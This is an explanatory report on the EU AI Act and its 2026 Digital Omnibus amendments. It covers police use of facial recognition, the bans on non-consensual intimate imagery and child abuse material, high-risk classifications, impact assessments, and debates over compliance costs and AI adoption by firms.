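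Police may use live identification in publicly accessible places only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. The third is to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, which range from terrorism and murder to environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

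The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, sets out the procedure:

1. The member state must first pass a law that allows such use. It can permit all three purposes, some of them or none.
2. The police complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it afterwards.
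3. They apply to a court or an independent authority for each use. It must find, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary, proportionate and limited in time, place and the people sought.
4. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
5. They notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. The Commission publishes yearly totals.

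Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, although the cameras have to scan everybody else who walks past. No decision that harms someone's legal position may be based on a match alone.

The ban does not apply to shops or stadiums, although the GDPR restricts their use of biometric data. It also does not apply to searches of recorded footage, which the Act classes as high-risk. From December 2027, police who search recordings for a known suspect will need permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need it for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts. The Act does not specify how long the delay must be for a search to count as recorded rather than live.

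### Intimate images and child abuse material

Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council of the European Union introduced the provision in its negotiating mandate of March 2026, and Parliament included a similar ban on intimate content in its own. In comments that the Council collected from governments, Ireland supported the idea but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

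The final text distinguishes sellers from users. It forbids the sale of tools built to produce such material. It also forbids the sale of general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them without significant technical changes. A well-protected generator therefore does not become illegal to sell because one user gets around its safeguards. Editing a picture does not count as manipulation under the text if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of a sexual act.

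A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make the material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so The Next Web's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) is probably too broad in reporting that the ban covers anyone who uses an app in this way. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would instead fall under national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of such images.

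The ban on child sexual abuse material also covers images of children who do not exist. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) notes that AI can make realistic material without using a photograph of a child. The ban does not apply where national law recognises a right to handle such material.

On the day the bans took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how these apps reach users through their services, The Next Web reports. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It also published draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

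### High-risk uses in public services, policing and courts

The table summarises the Annex III entries that matter most to citizens, with examples of software that the Act or the Commission's draft guidelines treat as not high-risk.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits and healthcare | Assessing who is eligible; granting, cutting or reclaiming benefits | Sending an application to the right department |
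| Other essential services | Credit scores; risk and prices in life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls | Detecting financial fraud |
| Education | Admissions; marking; choosing a pupil's level; catching cheats in exams | Sorting applications by the school year applied for |
| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; lie detectors; judging evidence; profiling suspects | Money-laundering checks that a firm runs to meet its own legal duties |
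| Migration and borders | Lie detectors; assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum and visa applications; identifying people | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice | Helping judges to interpret facts and law | Removing names from judgments |
| Elections | Influencing the result or how people vote | Organising a campaign's logistics |

Under the draft guidelines, a system stays in Annex III even if a person makes the final decision or the provider requires human review. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks depends on what the software contributes. A chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age can qualify, but one that advises on whether the applicant meets the legal conditions cannot. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can also qualify, but not if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful". An authority cannot get around these limits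 by splitting one system into several harmless modules, because the Commission would assess the modules together.

These boundaries could still change. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the draft came out on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and has no timetable for adoption. Only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, which worries the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an advisory body. FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) singles out decisions on public benefits and asylum as sensitive. In its press release, FRA asks authorities to apply the exemption narrowly and monitor its use, and wants the Commission to revise the rules if companies abuse them. The draft guidelines partly meet these requests, since they exclude from the exemption anything that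 scores, ranks or recommends.

### The public register and the exceptions for security

Anyone can search the EU database in which providers register their high-risk systems. Public authorities must also register their own use of these systems, with a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment. A journalist could look up which cities use AI to assess benefit claims, for example. Authorities must not use a system that its provider has not registered. Private employers do not have to register their use.

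Police, migration and border authorities register in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can see. They supply less information there and leave out the summary of the impact assessment. They also get other concessions:

- In an urgent case, police can start to use a high-risk system before anyone has authorised it or completed the usual conformity assessment.
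- Two people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but the law can waive this for police and border authorities if it considers the check disproportionate.
- Police can delay or limit what they tell the people concerned, under the EU's separate data protection rules for law enforcement.
- AI in the EU's large migration and security databases has until the end of 2030 to comply if it was in use before August 2027.

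The whole Act, including its bans, leaves out AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

European Digital Rights (a network of civil liberties groups), Amnesty International and others objected to these exceptions during the negotiations. They argued that the Act protects people least where the state has the most power over them. Someone whom software has marked as a security risk may never learn that the software exists, and so be unable to challenge it. The groups wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition, because cameras and software that a city installs to find missing children could later be used for other purposes. They also feared that governments would label ordinary surveillance as national security.

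Governments replied that police need these tools for abductions and terrorist threats, and that a public register could reveal police methods to suspects. When the Council set its negotiating position in December 2022, it said the changes for police were needed to keep sensitive operational data confidential. On national security, governments cited the EU treaties, which leave the matter to member states.

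The treaty argument is sound for intelligence services but does not cover everything a government might call security. The exemption applies only to tools used exclusively for exempt purposes, so a tool that ordinary police also use falls under the Act. In 2020 the Court of Justice also held that a state cannot set aside EU law merely by invoking national security. The case for secrecy is weaker, because a suspect would learn almost nothing about an investigation from a register entry recording that a force uses software to estimate reoffending. The Act could have made that much public while keeping operational details secret.

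### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do this for systems in every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must do it only for systems used for individuals' credit scores or for life and health insurance.

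The deployer must describe:

1. the process in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which people and groups the system is likely to affect
4. what specific harm they could suffer, given what the provider has disclosed
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

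The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when any of these points changes. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case. To limit duplication, *Article 27* also lets it refer to, or copy from, its GDPR data protection impact assessment.

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment. It follows the order of Article 27 and comes with a notice on who must carry out an assessment and when, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has sought deployers willing to test the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the questionnaire once it is final, and the Commission plans to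 offer it as an online tool.

The assessment is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests. No authority has to approve it, and Article 27 does not require a deployer to abandon a system if the risks turn out to be high. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million for breaching some other deployer duties, but the penalty for breaching this one depends on national law. The deployer also does not have to consult the people affected. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for EU-funded researchers, adds a stage for analysing and managing the risks and discusses participation separately.

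The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions anticipated some of these problems. ENNHRI (2025) asked the Commission to require that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does, and to state that the assessment's main purpose is to prevent violations. It also asked for a public consultation on the template, and that consultation is now under way. A questionnaire can prompt a city to think about who might lose a benefit by mistake, but it can hardly create duties that Article 27 lacks.

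### Chatbots, generated content and deepfakes

Article 50 contains the transparency duties. Users of a chatbot, such as a city's online assistant, must be told at the start of the conversation that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, except those the public can use to report a crime. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric sorting must tell the people exposed to it, again with an exception for detecting or investigating crime.

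The maker of a tool that generates content and whoever uses it have separate duties. The maker must mark the output so that other software can detect it, unless the tool only helps with standard editing, as a spelling checker does. The user must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic generated or altered images, sound or video that would pass for a real person, place or event. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice that does not spoil it is enough. Generated text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, as at a newspaper that edits its AI-written articles.

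*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) shows that the date of 2 December 2026 applies only to the machine-readable mark, though The Next Web describes it as the day labelling became compulsory even for older systems. The Omnibus did not postpone chatbot notices or deepfake labels, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

The Act leaves the technical methods to codes of practice. The first draft of the code on marking, from December 2025, proposed combining digitally signed information in the file with an invisible watermark in the content itself. The signed information carries more detail about where an image came from, but a screenshot removes it, while the watermark may survive. The draft also proposed that makers offer free tools for detecting their marks. For visible labels, the Commission has published optional icons, one for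 fully generated content and one for human work that AI has altered.

### A city flags welfare applications for checks

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications a year for income support. It wants to use a model trained on past investigations to flag applications that may contain errors or fraud. A caseworker would then examine each flagged application.

The model counts as AI because it learned from past cases, whereas a system that applied a fixed rule would not. FRA still wants authorities to read the definition broadly, because simple systems can discriminate too.

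The Commission's draft guidelines class an almost identical case as high-risk. The caseworker's involvement does not change that, because a flag can itself lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply because the model profiles applicants. Software that only sent back incomplete forms could qualify for that exemption.

If the city has the model built and runs it under its own name, it also takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

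In the impact assessment, the city should consider the people it will flag by mistake. Assume that 200 of the 10,000 applications contain a serious error. If the model finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it flags 140 applications correctly and 980 incorrectly, so seven out of eight flagged applications contain no serious error. The city has to say how long it will delay these applicants' payments, whether the mistakes fall more often on single parents or migrants, and how an applicant can complain. It must also give caseworkers enough time to check the model's flags and reject those that are wrong. If caseworkers simply freeze every flagged payment, the flag may count as an automated decision under the GDPR, for the same reason as the credit score in the SCHUFA case.

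The city then notifies the supervisor, registers its use and tells applicants about the model. Anyone who loses a benefit can ask what part the model played. But a city that starts using the model before December 2027 has until August 2030 to meet the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the model's design. Until then, applicants depend mainly on the GDPR, equality law and national welfare law.

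The bans already apply, and the choice of data can breach them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a welfare agency engages in prohibited social scoring if it estimates fraud from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social media, because these have no apparent connection with fraud. The city could also break the ban on social scoring with relevant data if the consequences were excessive, for example if it stopped all support for months because of one missed appointment. The ban on crime prediction would apply if the city tried to predict who would commit criminal fraud from personal profiles alone, with no facts about the claim.

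Declared income and earlier overpayments are therefore fairly safe to use. Other data are harder to judge, because under the 2026 draft a lawful system may use "demographic, behavioural, and financial data" to predict fraud. Electricity records can show whether anyone lives at an address, but the power company collected them for a different purpose. A court would have to decide whether the records are closely enough connected to their use in predicting fraud.

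## What theory and cost estimates predict for firms

The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet measure what they will cost software companies, employers or cities. Critics expect the AI Act to raise costs, delay purchases and keep some products out of Europe. Its defenders expect it to build trust and steer companies towards better products, and they attribute Europe's lag in AI to other causes.

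### What the critics expect

The critics' best-known text is the September 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. He argued that compliance obligations pile up and divert money from research to documentation, according to *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026). In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the Act's main duties for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, makes the same complaint about the rules on AI at work.

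The critics' oldest argument is that the fixed costs of regulation are harder on small companies than on large ones. A company must learn the rules, write procedures and appoint someone to oversee compliance whether it sells one product or fifty. A small company spreads these costs over fewer sales, so it may leave the regulated market or never enter it, which helps its larger rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies can use regulation to keep newcomers out. If the fixed-cost argument is right, small firms should be more likely than large ones to avoid high-risk uses of AI.

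Critics also expect firms to repeat work because the laws overlap. A company that uses a tool to rank job applicants already describes it in a data protection impact assessment and again in talks with the works council. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE complains that some EU laws repeat or contradict each other. It says its members' compliance costs have risen 13% in six years.

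Finally, critics expect suppliers to withhold products from Europe. A supplier compares the profit from selling there with the cost of complying and the risk of a fine. For a large company, the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, while the profit comes only from European sales, so a global company risks more than a local one with the same European sales. Meta and Apple have blamed EU rules for holding back AI features. In 2021 the Commission expected few suppliers to stay away, because the EU makes up about a fifth of the world market and every competitor there faces the same requirements.

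### Why uncertainty can delay a purchase

A firm may put off buying a tool because it does not know which rules will apply, even if the rules turn out to be mild. Suppose a tool costs 100. It returns 130 if it is not high-risk and 80 if it is, because compliance then costs 50. The firm considers both outcomes equally likely, so buying now earns it 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 80 − 100 = 5 on average.

The firm can also wait a year until the authorities have decided whether the tool is high-risk. If it is, the firm does not buy it and loses nothing. If it is not, the firm buys it and earns 30, which is worth 27.3 today at a discount rate of 10%. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worth half of that, or about 13.6. This is more than the value of buying now, although buying now would also be profitable.

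With these returns, the firm waits whenever it estimates the chance of a high-risk classification at more than 12%.

The result depends on the firm being unable to get its money back. If it could cancel and lose only 2 instead of 20, buying now would earn 14 on average, and it would go ahead. Companies rent much of their office software by the month, so the argument applies better to a warehouse system that takes a year to install than to a chatbot.

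Clearer rules would solve only part of the problem. A firm would buy the tool at once if it learned that the tool was not high-risk, but would never buy it if it learned the opposite. Critics often treat uncertainty and compliance costs as one complaint, but guidance can resolve only the uncertainty. Firms deterred by the costs would need a law that is narrower or cheaper to comply with.

The postponement of the high-risk rules has opposing effects on firms. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a paper from a Spanish research foundation, warned that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would create uncertainty and damage the EU's credibility. But the exemption for systems already on the market gives firms a reason to release tools before the rules apply. An exempt tool would return about 130 whichever class it belonged to, so theory predicts a rush of releases in 2027.

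### What the defenders expect

When it proposed the Act, the Commission expected people to trust and use AI more if they could rely on legal requirements and enforce them in court. It also expected suppliers to invest more once they knew what was lawful. It thought small companies would gain most, because customers already trust well-known companies and a start-up can hardly afford to adapt its product to 27 national laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports the same hopes for trust and legal clarity. Unions and consumer groups also argue that people accept AI more readily when they have rights against it.

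This argument is stronger for products that people can avoid, as when a patient refuses an AI diagnosis or a shopper chooses another website. Job applicants and benefit claimants do not choose the software that employers and cities use, so their trust has little effect on sales. At work, trust matters mainly where a works council can refuse to approve a tool.

Some defenders go further and expect regulation to improve innovation. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to innovate, and that these innovations can offset part or all of the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. Tomić and Dragičević note that its weak version, in which rules lead to some innovation, has some empirical support. The strong version, in which companies end up more competitive, remains disputed.

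A related theory holds that rules change the direction of innovation more than its amount. Carbon prices, for example, have moved patenting from combustion engines towards cleaner technology. The AI Act could similarly shift innovation towards methods that detect bias or explain a decision. Tomić and Dragičević add that this works best when governments also fund the favoured technology. They count the EU's €43 billion programme for computer chips as such support for AI, whereas the GDPR came with no comparable funding. They also tested these ideas on patents, and the results appear with the evidence on investment since the Act.

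The law professor Anu Bradford argued in 2024 that Europe can regulate technology and still develop it. She attributes Europe's lag to shallow capital markets, a fragmented single market, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent. Funcas also concluded that Europe's problem is a lack of scale rather than regulation. Draghi also blamed fragmented markets and scarce capital, so he and Bradford disagree mostly about how much regulation adds to the problem. If Bradford is right, loosening the AI Act should do little to help European AI companies.

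In 2020 the European Parliament's researchers estimated that common EU rules on the ethics of AI and related technologies could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national action. This estimated benefit is far larger than any cost estimate in the debate, but it depends on assumptions about trust and national laws that nobody could check at the time.

### Where the cost figures come from

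Most of the cost figures in the debate come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies produced for the Commission. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues considered an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create and estimated how many minutes each would take. The tasks would take 343 hours in total, or about €11,000 at €32 an hour. Extra data, security tests and a fifth of one employee's time raised the estimate to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

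| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |

Companies would do some of this work without any law. To allow for that, Renda and colleagues assumed that the most data-intensive industry already did half of it and that other industries would catch up over time. This lowered their cost estimate to €18,629 by 2025. They did not observe how much of the work firms already did.

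In its impact assessment, the Commission then estimated a much lower cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It left out the cost of accuracy and robustness, because a company has to make its product work anyway, and the cost of human oversight, because the customer pays for that. It then counted about two thirds of the remaining €10,780. It added €3,000 to €7,500 where an outside body has to check the documentation.

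Leaving out oversight only moves the cost from the seller to the buyer. The Commission estimated the buyer's cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or roughly a tenth of one employee's time. That may be too low for some public bodies. The city in the earlier welfare example would receive 1,120 flagged applications a year. If a caseworker spent half an hour on each, the checks would take 560 hours and cost about €18,000 at the wage used in the study, although the city would do some of that work without the software.

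The Commission also left out the cost of setting up a quality management system. Its staff said that most companies making AI already have one and that counting it would be "misleading", according to *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) by ITIF, an American technology think tank. This omission matters more than the others because a company without such a system would pay an estimated €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and take its first product through the checks, then €71,400 a year, according to Renda and colleagues.

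Those larger figures come from only two interviews with one person, Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching a medical device. The team showed his figures to a workshop, where six of the eleven people who answered considered them the most realistic. Medical devices are a sensible comparison, but a company that sells hiring software may need less, or may have to start from a lower level.

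The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion before approving a revised version in March 2021.

### One system or fifty

Providers usually check their own compliance for the uses listed in Annex III, so most of the outside audits that Cobbaert priced will not take place. The table below shows first-year costs for a company without a quality management system. It leaves out the cost of those audits and adds the yearly cost of the five requirements.

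| First-year cost per system | Firm with one system | Firm with fifty systems |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up quality and security procedures | €114,900–194,900 | €2,300–3,900 |
| One employee to maintain them | €62,400 | €1,250 |
| Documentation for the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| The five requirements | €29,300 | €29,300 |
| Total | €216,600–316,600 | €42,800–64,400 |
| Share of a €170,000 development cost | 127–186% | 25–38% |

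The small firm pays about five times as much per system, and more than it spent developing the product. These totals are rough, because they count some documentation twice and a firm with fifty systems would need more than one person to look after them. But even five people would raise that firm's cost per system by only about €5,000.

A firm with one AI system would pay about €79,000 to €99,000 if it already had a quality management system. (The study's table swaps the headings for firms with and without one, but its text shows which is which.) The Commission claimed that most companies have a quality management system. If that were true of small software firms, the cost problem would be much smaller, but Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to have one.

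The number of employees matters too. Renda and colleagues treated half of most set-up costs as fixed and let the other half grow with the workforce, up to 100 people:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × employees / 100

With outside audits included, a firm of 100 people would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year, or at most about €4,000 per employee. By the same formula, a firm of ten would pay roughly €177,000 to €252,000, or at least €17,700 per employee.

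In its impact assessment, the Commission argued nearly the opposite. It said that most of the additional costs recur with every new system, so a large company gains little from having many. That is true of the costs it counted, because it left out the quality management system, the main cost that does not recur. It concluded that the rules "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", but soon afterwards acknowledged that they might discourage some small firms at the margin.

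The Commission put the average annual value added of a firm with fewer than ten employees at €69,000, so even its low estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 for one system would take about a tenth of that. The same amount would be trivial for a large company with €71.6 million in value added.

The Digital Omnibus allows independent small and medium-sized firms to use a simpler quality management system. This addresses the right part of this problem, because setting up and maintaining such a system is the largest cost in the table. If the change halved the set-up cost, a firm with one system would save €57,000 to €97,000 in its first year. The actual saving will depend on how simple a system the authorities accept.

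Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Most of the experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, as did Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament. At twice that wage, the five requirements would cost about €53,000 per system each year. Renda and colleagues also left out fees for outside lawyers and did not estimate the sales a company loses while preparing its product for the market. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* lists further gaps, including the higher prices customers might pay, the effect of the bans and any gain in trust.

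### The €31 billion estimate

The most quoted forecast appeared three months after the Commission's proposal. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF).

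The €31 billion is 17% of EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025, which adds up to about €182 billion in the higher of the study's two forecasts. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study team's reply, objected that Mueller had applied the full cost to every AI system in Europe and ignored the work that companies already do. The study had assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected 5% to 15%. With both corrections, the study's cost figures for the same five years add up to €2.4 billion, or €1 billion in its lower forecast.

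Mueller replied to such criticism that the estimate depends entirely on the share of systems that count as high-risk. He had reasoned that about 35% of the economy by value belonged to high-risk sectors such as education, health and finance. But the Act regulates uses rather than sectors, so a school's admissions software is high-risk but its timetable software is not. CEPS is clearly right on this point, though its own figure of 10% was also a guess, made before legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses.

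The predicted 20% fall in AI investment has a similar flaw. If high-risk systems receive a tenth of that investment, cancelling every high-risk project would reduce the total by only 10%. For investment to fall by 20%, the Act would also have to deter companies from building systems it barely regulates. Uncertainty could deter them, but then the delay argument would explain the fall better than the compliance bill. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) says that its €31 billion estimate leaves out such deterrent effects.

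Mueller was closer to the truth on small firms. He put the cost for a small business with one high-risk product at up to €400,000, which a Commission official told Tech Monitor was false. CEPS suggested that he had added the yearly upkeep to the highest set-up cost. But Renda and colleagues had added the same two costs for a firm of 100 people with no quality management system. Mueller's mistake was to apply that total to firms with up to 50 employees, for which Renda and colleagues had calculated at most €319,000.

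The press release also made a more serious error by giving Mueller's €400,000 as the cost for a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. An employer that only buys an applicant-ranking tool does not need a quality management system, so it would pay a small fraction of that.

Voss used the same sum to warn that an average small or medium-sized firm, with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, would lose 40% of its profit. But €10 million is the EU's upper limit on turnover for a small enterprise, and the average firm is far smaller. Most of the loss would also fall in the first year, and upkeep after that would take about 7% of such a firm's profit.

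### Newer figures and what they leave out

All of these estimates are for a draft of the law that changed before it passed. The Commission had considered a separate fundamental rights impact assessment and rejected it as unnecessary, but the final Act requires one. Legislators also added the right to an explanation and the chapter on general-purpose models. But they introduced the exemption for minor tasks too, so fewer systems count as high-risk.

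The European Commission also assumed in 2021 that a large set of technical standards would be ready within three or four years, in time for the rules to apply, but they were not. It conceded in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the 2026 amendments, that delays to standards and national authorities risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs".

In the same proposal, the Commission estimated that the amendments would save businesses, authorities and the public €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It carried out no impact assessment for them, reasoning that they were technical and left no real options to compare. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, a paper from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the estimates for the whole digital package simplistic and one-sided, and warned that the changes could create new uncertainty and loopholes.

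The expected savings are hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2021 forecast that high-risk duties would cost suppliers a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The Commission later expected modest amendments to save nearly as much, although those savings may be spread over several years and may not all go to suppliers. Either the forecast was too low, the savings estimate is too high, or both.

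The final law should save less than the proposal because Parliament and the Council kept the duties on AI literacy and registration that the Commission had wanted to remove. The trade publication eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* puts the savings from simpler documentation for smaller firms, which the final law kept, at €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) projects that its whole package on digital rules will save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

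DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, gives a higher estimate, saying in The Parliament Magazine that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues gave the same number in 2021 as their upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, so DIGITALEUROPE's figure may come from that older, global estimate. The association also attributes costs of €60.2 billion a year to cybersecurity rules. If both figures are right, the AI Act is a minor part of the burden that EU regulation places on its members.

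None of these figures covers the rules that the planned Quality Jobs Act could introduce for management software that is not AI. Better figures for the AI Act itself may take years. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) schedules an evaluation of the Act for 2029, little more than a year after the first high-risk duties apply.

### How firms could avoid the duties

A company with a high-risk system can arrange the product so that the Act's duties do not apply, but cost models assume that it either complies or gives up. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the Act for such openings the way security researchers search software for weaknesses, looking for conduct that obeys the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and saves money. Because the law is so new, they found little documented avoidance and relied partly on older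 cases. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.

A company can try to escape the Act altogether, use one of its exemptions or move its product into a category with lighter duties. For the applicant-ranking tool, this could work in several ways:

- **Adding a person.** The seller says that the software only advises a recruiter and so has no real autonomy. This is weak, because the Commission's draft guidelines keep a system in Annex III even if a person makes the final decision.
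- **Adding fixed rules.** The seller trains a model on past hires, turns the result into a points table and sells the table as ordinary software. The Act excludes only systems whose rules people alone have defined, so the table should not qualify, but an authority would first have to discover where it came from.
- **Moving the work abroad.** Staff outside the EU read the ranking and send the employer a shortlist. The Act covers output intended for use in the EU, though the seller could argue that the employer receives a human decision.
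- **Calling it research.** Systems made solely for scientific research are exempt. A company could develop a tool under that label and let its data or methods leak into a commercial product.
- **Selling a general assistant.** The seller markets a general-purpose product and leaves customers to discover that it can rank applicants.

Publishing the tool as open-source software would not help, because that exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

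The general assistant is probably the most practical route. The provider's duties then pass to the employer's personnel department, which knows far less about the system than its maker does. Yew and colleagues give a similar example from education, in which a company presents a product for schools as a general-purpose model with many possible uses.

Some changes that look like avoidance are what the law intends. If a seller of recruitment software stops ranking applicants and only puts their applications into a common format, applicants no longer face the risk from ranking. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission said suppliers might shift investment towards uses the Act does not cover. Its example was recruitment software that is profitable only if nobody has to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission accepted that the EU might lose such a product.

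Critics would see this shift away from high-risk uses as lost innovation, while defenders would see it as innovation in a better direction. Evidence of the shift would settle the argument only if it also showed what companies built instead and whether the people affected were better off.

Both camps also worry about weak enforcement. Companies that comply fear that non-compliant rivals will undercut them, and unions fear that rights will go unenforced. The figures above suggest that these fears are reasonable. A software company with a turnover of €10 million faces a maximum fine of €300,000 for breaching the high-risk duties. If it has one system and no quality management system, complying could cost it €216,600 to €316,600 in the first year. If it puts the chance of receiving the maximum fine at one in ten, the expected fine is only €30,000. An authority that finds a breach can also order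 the product off the market, which would hurt a company with a single product far more than the fine, but this threat also depends on the breach being found.

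## What firms and workers report in surveys

Statistical offices, industry associations and the Commission have asked thousands of European firms whether they use AI and what keeps them from using more. Firms can describe what they do and what worries them, but they can't reliably say what they would have bought under different rules. The obstacles they name therefore don't measure the effect of the law.

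### How many firms use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in both 2021 and 2023, 13% in 2024 and 20% in 2025 (Statistik Austria, 2026). Part of the 2025 increase comes from a wider definition. Eurostat counted eight kinds of AI technology that year and seven before, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian chamber of commerce.

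Several national statistics offices have published 2026 figures for the share of firms using AI. In Germany the share rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland reached 55%, up 17 percentage points, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Latvia reached 18.5%, up 6.3 points, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). The AI Act's first bans were in force throughout that year, so they have not stopped firms from taking up AI, though firms might have done so faster without the Act.

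AI use varies between countries by much more than a common EU law could explain. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5% of Romanian firms, although the AI Act and the GDPR apply in both countries. National labour law and enforcement differ, but Denmark is known for strong employee representation.

AI use rises with firm size. In 2025, 17% of EU firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 30% of those with 50 to 249 and 55% of larger ones. AI World calculates that the gap between large and small firms grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025. This is weak evidence for critics' view that regulation holds back small firms most, because the duties with the highest fixed costs do not apply yet and small firms are also behind in using software that the AI Act does not regulate. In Latvia, 96% of large firms and 33% of small ones use enterprise resource planning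 software, which manages orders, stock and accounts. That gap is wider than the Latvian gap for AI.

The Commission's Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 found that 42% of small and mid-sized firms use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). The 42% is much higher than Eurostat's figure, but the Eurobarometer is more recent and also counts management software that contains no AI. A firm whose only such tool is a warehouse scanner with a fixed time limit would count as a user in the Eurobarometer but not in Eurostat's figures.

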